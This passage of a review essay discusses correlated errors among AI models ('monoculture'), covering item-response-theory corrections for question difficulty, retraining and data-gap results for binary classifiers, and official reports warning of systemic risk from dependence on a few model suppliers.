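Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such results depend heavily on what researchers treat as independent. Garg also co-wrote the leaderboard study, and Raghavan co-wrote the original paper on algorithmic monoculture. Their main example is question difficulty. Two models that answer independently will still both be wrong more often than their overall accuracy suggests, because both do worse on hard questions, just as separately written programs did on difficult demands.

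Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with a method from educational testing called *item response theory*. The probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i \theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is higher for easier items, and $a_i$ measures how much ability matters for that item. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. After estimating these numbers, they calculated how far the models' remaining errors were correlated. On the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the apparent excess agreement shrank greatly, and some of it became slightly negative.

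This does not show that the models are independent. The method has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so it will treat questions as hard if they fall in a blind spot that all the models share. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated. The estimated correlation between OpenAI's models rose as they added models from other companies, which could answer some questions that OpenAI's could not. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

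Their analysis treats each possible answer as a separate item, so a tempting wrong answer can count as difficult. That may be right if the answer would tempt anyone, but not if it tempts only language models trained on similar text. Also, if the answer key is wrong, accurate models that all give the right answer will appear to share an error, which would make agreement look higher among better models.

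Ross and colleagues removed only the effect of the gap between price and value, but the situations the model traders faced also differed in recent price trends and analysts' opinions. Some of the remaining correlation may therefore come from sensible reactions to the same information.

A customer deciding whether to add a second supplier can ignore much of this dispute, because she needs to know how often both models will be wrong on the same question, whatever the cause. The cause matters when she considers paying more for a supplier with different data or methods. Such a supplier could remove a blind spot that the models share, but would do little about questions that are hard for every model.

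*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a 2025 comparison of 50 language models on six prediction tasks, also casts doubt on the more extreme claims. It finds that the models are similar, but that few people get a bad result from all of them and have no recourse. Rewording the instructions to a single model also produced some variety. This is far cheaper than training another model, but it leaves the model's other shared flaws in place.

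### Retraining and gaps in the data

A developer could instead train several models on one data set. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask when this makes the models less likely to all fail the same person. They study models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

Training usually involves random choices, such as the initial values of the parameters, which a computer generates from a number called a *seed*. Suppose a model trained with new data and a new seed has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant. If three developers each collect their own data and choose their own seeds, the chance that all three models reject her is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000.

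With a single data set, the result depends on where the 10 percent comes from. If one seed in ten produces a model that rejects her, three new seeds again reduce the chance that all three reject her to 1 in 1,000. But if one data set in ten lacks the examples needed to judge her correctly, all three models will reject her whenever the developer has such a data set. The chance then stays at 1 in 10, however often the developer retrains.

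Cohen and colleagues prove that retraining helps if the training method is *replicable*, meaning that the same seed nearly always produces the same model even when the data are a different sample from the same population. Because a new sample rarely changes the model, its errors must depend mostly on the seed, so retraining with a new seed gives the applicant a new chance.

Gaps in the data are harder to overcome. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified people whom a model will recognize only if the training data include at least one of them. If a share *p* of the population belongs to the group, the chance that a random sample of *m* people contains none of them is

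$$(1-p)^m \approx e^{-pm}$$

To reduce this chance to γ, the developer needs about ln(1/γ)/*p* examples:

| Chance that the group is missing | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 37% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 4,600 |
| 0.1% | 6,900 |
| 0.01% | 9,200 |

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some learning problems, any method that limits the chance of a joint failure to γ needs an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ), even if the method produces many models.

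This cost is modest. Each tenfold reduction in the risk requires another 2,300 examples, whereas demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower by testing takes about ten times as long. The data are also a design cost, which the developer pays only once. If 1,000 examples cost $1 million, reducing the chance of a gap from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would cost about $2.3 million, or $2,300 for each of 1,000 deployments. A second training run on the old data might cost less, but it would not fill the gap.

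The calculation assumes that the data are a random sample of the people the model will serve. If the developer collects records only from current customers, and the missing group has never been able to become customers, collecting ten times as many records will leave the same gap. To fill it, the developer has to collect data in a different way.

These results concern simple decisions in the worst case, not language models, but they suggest that retraining alone would not remove the errors Kim and colleagues measured. Different companies already train their models separately, so the models' shared errors probably come from something else, such as overlapping data, similar methods or hard questions.

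A developer with a fixed amount of data can also train two models on separate halves of it. Cohen and colleagues note that for some problems, this can make joint errors rarer, on average, than training one model on all the data and copying it. Each model learns from fewer examples, so splitting the data may make sense when a person needs only one of two decision-makers to get the answer right, but not when every error is serious.

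### Official warnings and observed failures

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure. It warns that a fault in one model could affect healthcare, finance, education and other sectors at once. It also warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. Failures from a fault in one model would usually have a common cause rather than cascade from one application to another, because every application would have the fault from the start.

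The conclusion is mainly an inference from how many services depend on the same models. It describes what can happen without estimating how often such failures occur. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that there was little research on predicting or preventing them. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also identified dependence on a few AI suppliers as a possible source of systemic risk, and a parliamentary committee heard evidence that British firms relied too heavily on these suppliers. These are also warnings about what could happen, as are most of the insurers' concerns.

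The GPT-4o update is direct evidence that one company's mistake can change a model's behaviour for a huge number of people within two days. The pymetrics data show repeated rejection in real hiring, but not how much of it the shared vendor caused. Neither case involved simultaneous failures across several sectors, the danger the 2026 safety report emphasizes.
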